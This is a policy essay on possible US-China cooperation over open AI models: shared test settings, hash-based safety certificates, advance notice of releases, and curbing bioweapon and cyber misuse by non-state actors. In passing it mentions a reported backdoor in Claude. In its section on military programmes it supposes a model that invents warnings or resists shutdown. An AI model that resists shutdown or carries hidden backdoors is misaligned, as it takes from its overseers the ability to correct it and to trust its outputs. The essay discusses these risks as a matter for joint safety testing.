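A working group could begin with test settings. Japan's AI Safety Institute initially underrated GLM-5.3 badly because of the settings it used, and American and Chinese testers who disagreed about a model would first need to rule out a similar mistake. They could run the same tests with the same settings on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, then compare logs.

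Washington would gain better evidence about models that American companies already use, and perhaps safer versions of them. Beijing would learn from American testing methods and could use results that Americans had reproduced to answer claims that Chinese models are dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a subject on which both sides need help, since nobody knows how to keep an open model's safeguards working once users can alter the weights.

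Each side could check the other's scores by repeating the tests, but neither would hand over its best methods or be able to check whether the other had. The group would probably share older tests while each government kept newer ones private, as CAISI already does with one of its benchmarks.

The wrong delegates could ruin the group, as they did in Geneva. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have most of the knowledge and governments have the power to decide. Researchers may also stay away if they fear that attending will make it harder to travel or work abroad later.

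### One safety certificate for every model

The two governments could go further and certify models by the same tests, wherever the models were made. A Chinese developer with a certificate would have a good argument against an American ban. The United States would get a safety requirement that also applied to Chinese publishers, and American companies such as Amazon would find it easier to sell open models in China.

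Testers who certify a model's weights can put a hash on the certificate. This short code changes if anyone alters even one of a trillion weights, so a hospital that downloads the model can confirm that it has the tested file. There is no equally easy check for chips. Under American rules issued in January 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and Fudan University reports that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors.

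But the certificate would apply only to that exact file and would lapse as soon as a user fine-tuned the model. It would also give only limited assurance. If a model refused all 300 dangerous requests in a random sample, testers could be about 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 100 requests of that kind. With millions of users, even that rate could produce many dangerous answers.

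Politics is the bigger obstacle. According to Xiao, American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models, and China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Officials who have published such findings are unlikely to accept a certificate from the other side's laboratory. Beijing would also suspect that a common standard would be an American one. In May, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". Of the proposals here, certification looks least likely to succeed soon.

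### Notice before a major release

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The agreement reduced the chance that one side would mistake a test for an attack, without limiting either side's missiles. Both could check compliance because they could detect the launches.

A similar rule for open models would be just as easy to check, since releases are public and either government could compare the release date with the date of the notice. Much of the information already exists. Chinese companies have to register some exports of AI technology with MOFCOM in advance, and Bessent said in May that the American government was consulting Google and OpenAI about their release schedules. Each government would only have to pass on what it knew, although Washington has no registry of open releases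 and would depend on companies such as Amazon and Meta to volunteer their plans.

Advance notice of Chinese open releases would give American agencies time to test a strong model and repair software before criminals could download the model. Beijing would gain less from notice of American open releases, because Chinese developers already publish stronger open models. It would probably ask for notice of closed models too, to avoid being surprised by another model like Mythos.

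Advance notice of a release helps defenders more when it is longer and when they also get the model early. Moonshot gave eleven days' notice before publishing Kimi K3. In Commey's model, extending that to 30 days would raise selected defenders' chance of finishing their repairs first from 7 to 17 per cent, and 90 days would raise it to 37 per cent. Notice without early access would help much less. Sharing access is harder, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

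Companies might object that competitors would learn from advance notice when to expect a launch, and a three-month delay would be very expensive in a market where leads last about that long. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use the time to prepare sanctions or press for a cancellation. Notice would be easier to accept if the notice period were short and neither government could veto a release.

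### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

Both governments say they want to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for attacks. Xiao considers this the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests lists of unacceptable cyber activities and of infrastructure that both sides would protect. In Fudan University's view, the subject appeals to Bessent because it gives the two countries a shared threat and moves the discussion away from their military rivalry.

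Bessent said in May that the aim was to ensure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", but anyone can get hold of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. For open models, the two states would have to control particular skills before release, as Moonshot did with exploit-writing, or protect the targets. For example, they could agree that developers should remove detailed knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses from training data, and that companies selling synthetic DNA should screen their orders.

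Neither state would give up much, since its armed forces could keep whatever skills a public model lacked. Both would be safer from biological attacks, since an outbreak could reach either country wherever it began. Testers could partly check compliance by asking published models to help with dangerous tasks. However, the most useful test questions would be hazardous to share, and fine-tuning might restore a missing skill.

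An agreement on cyberattacks would be harder to reach than one on biological weapons. American officials often accuse Beijing of using private hackers, and in November Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous". If Washington asked for help against a group it believed worked for Chinese intelligence, the request would look like an accusation. Either government might also protect useful hackers while helping to catch the rest. A first agreement limited to biological weapons would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar to the Security Council in September, starting with a ban on using AI to make such weapons and later adding ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

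### What an agreement could do about military programmes

The main objection to all these proposals is that they leave military programmes untouched. A PLA institute could secretly fine-tune a certified model the day after its release, and the Pentagon could go on using closed models that no Chinese tester has seen. Signing an agreement would also reveal little about a government's intentions. If 90 per cent of states without a secret military model would sign, and 85 per cent of those with one would too, an official who saw a 50 per cent chance that the rival had no such model would raise that estimate to only 51 per cent after it signed.

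An agreement could still reduce how often officials have to guess whether the other country's military is behind an attack. Suppose criminals used a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals. With no contacts in Beijing, Washington might suspect a PLA operation. If testers in both countries already knew the model and had a working channel, they could quickly compare evidence of who had altered it and how. American officials wouldn't have to believe everything they heard, but they would have more evidence than the model's country of origin.

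Better civilian models could also make some military systems less prone to accidents. The PLA builds on DeepSeek and Qwen, and a fault in the original model may survive fine-tuning. If a joint test found that a model sometimes invented warnings or resisted shutdown, military engineers in both countries could read the result. American officials may dislike making a rival's weapons more reliable, but a false alarm from a system that helps the rival detect attacks could be as dangerous as the rival's competence.

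The two militaries would have to handle the rest directly. Xinhua's September list includes an agreement to conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI dialogue, and it is unclear from the announcement whether it will cover AI.
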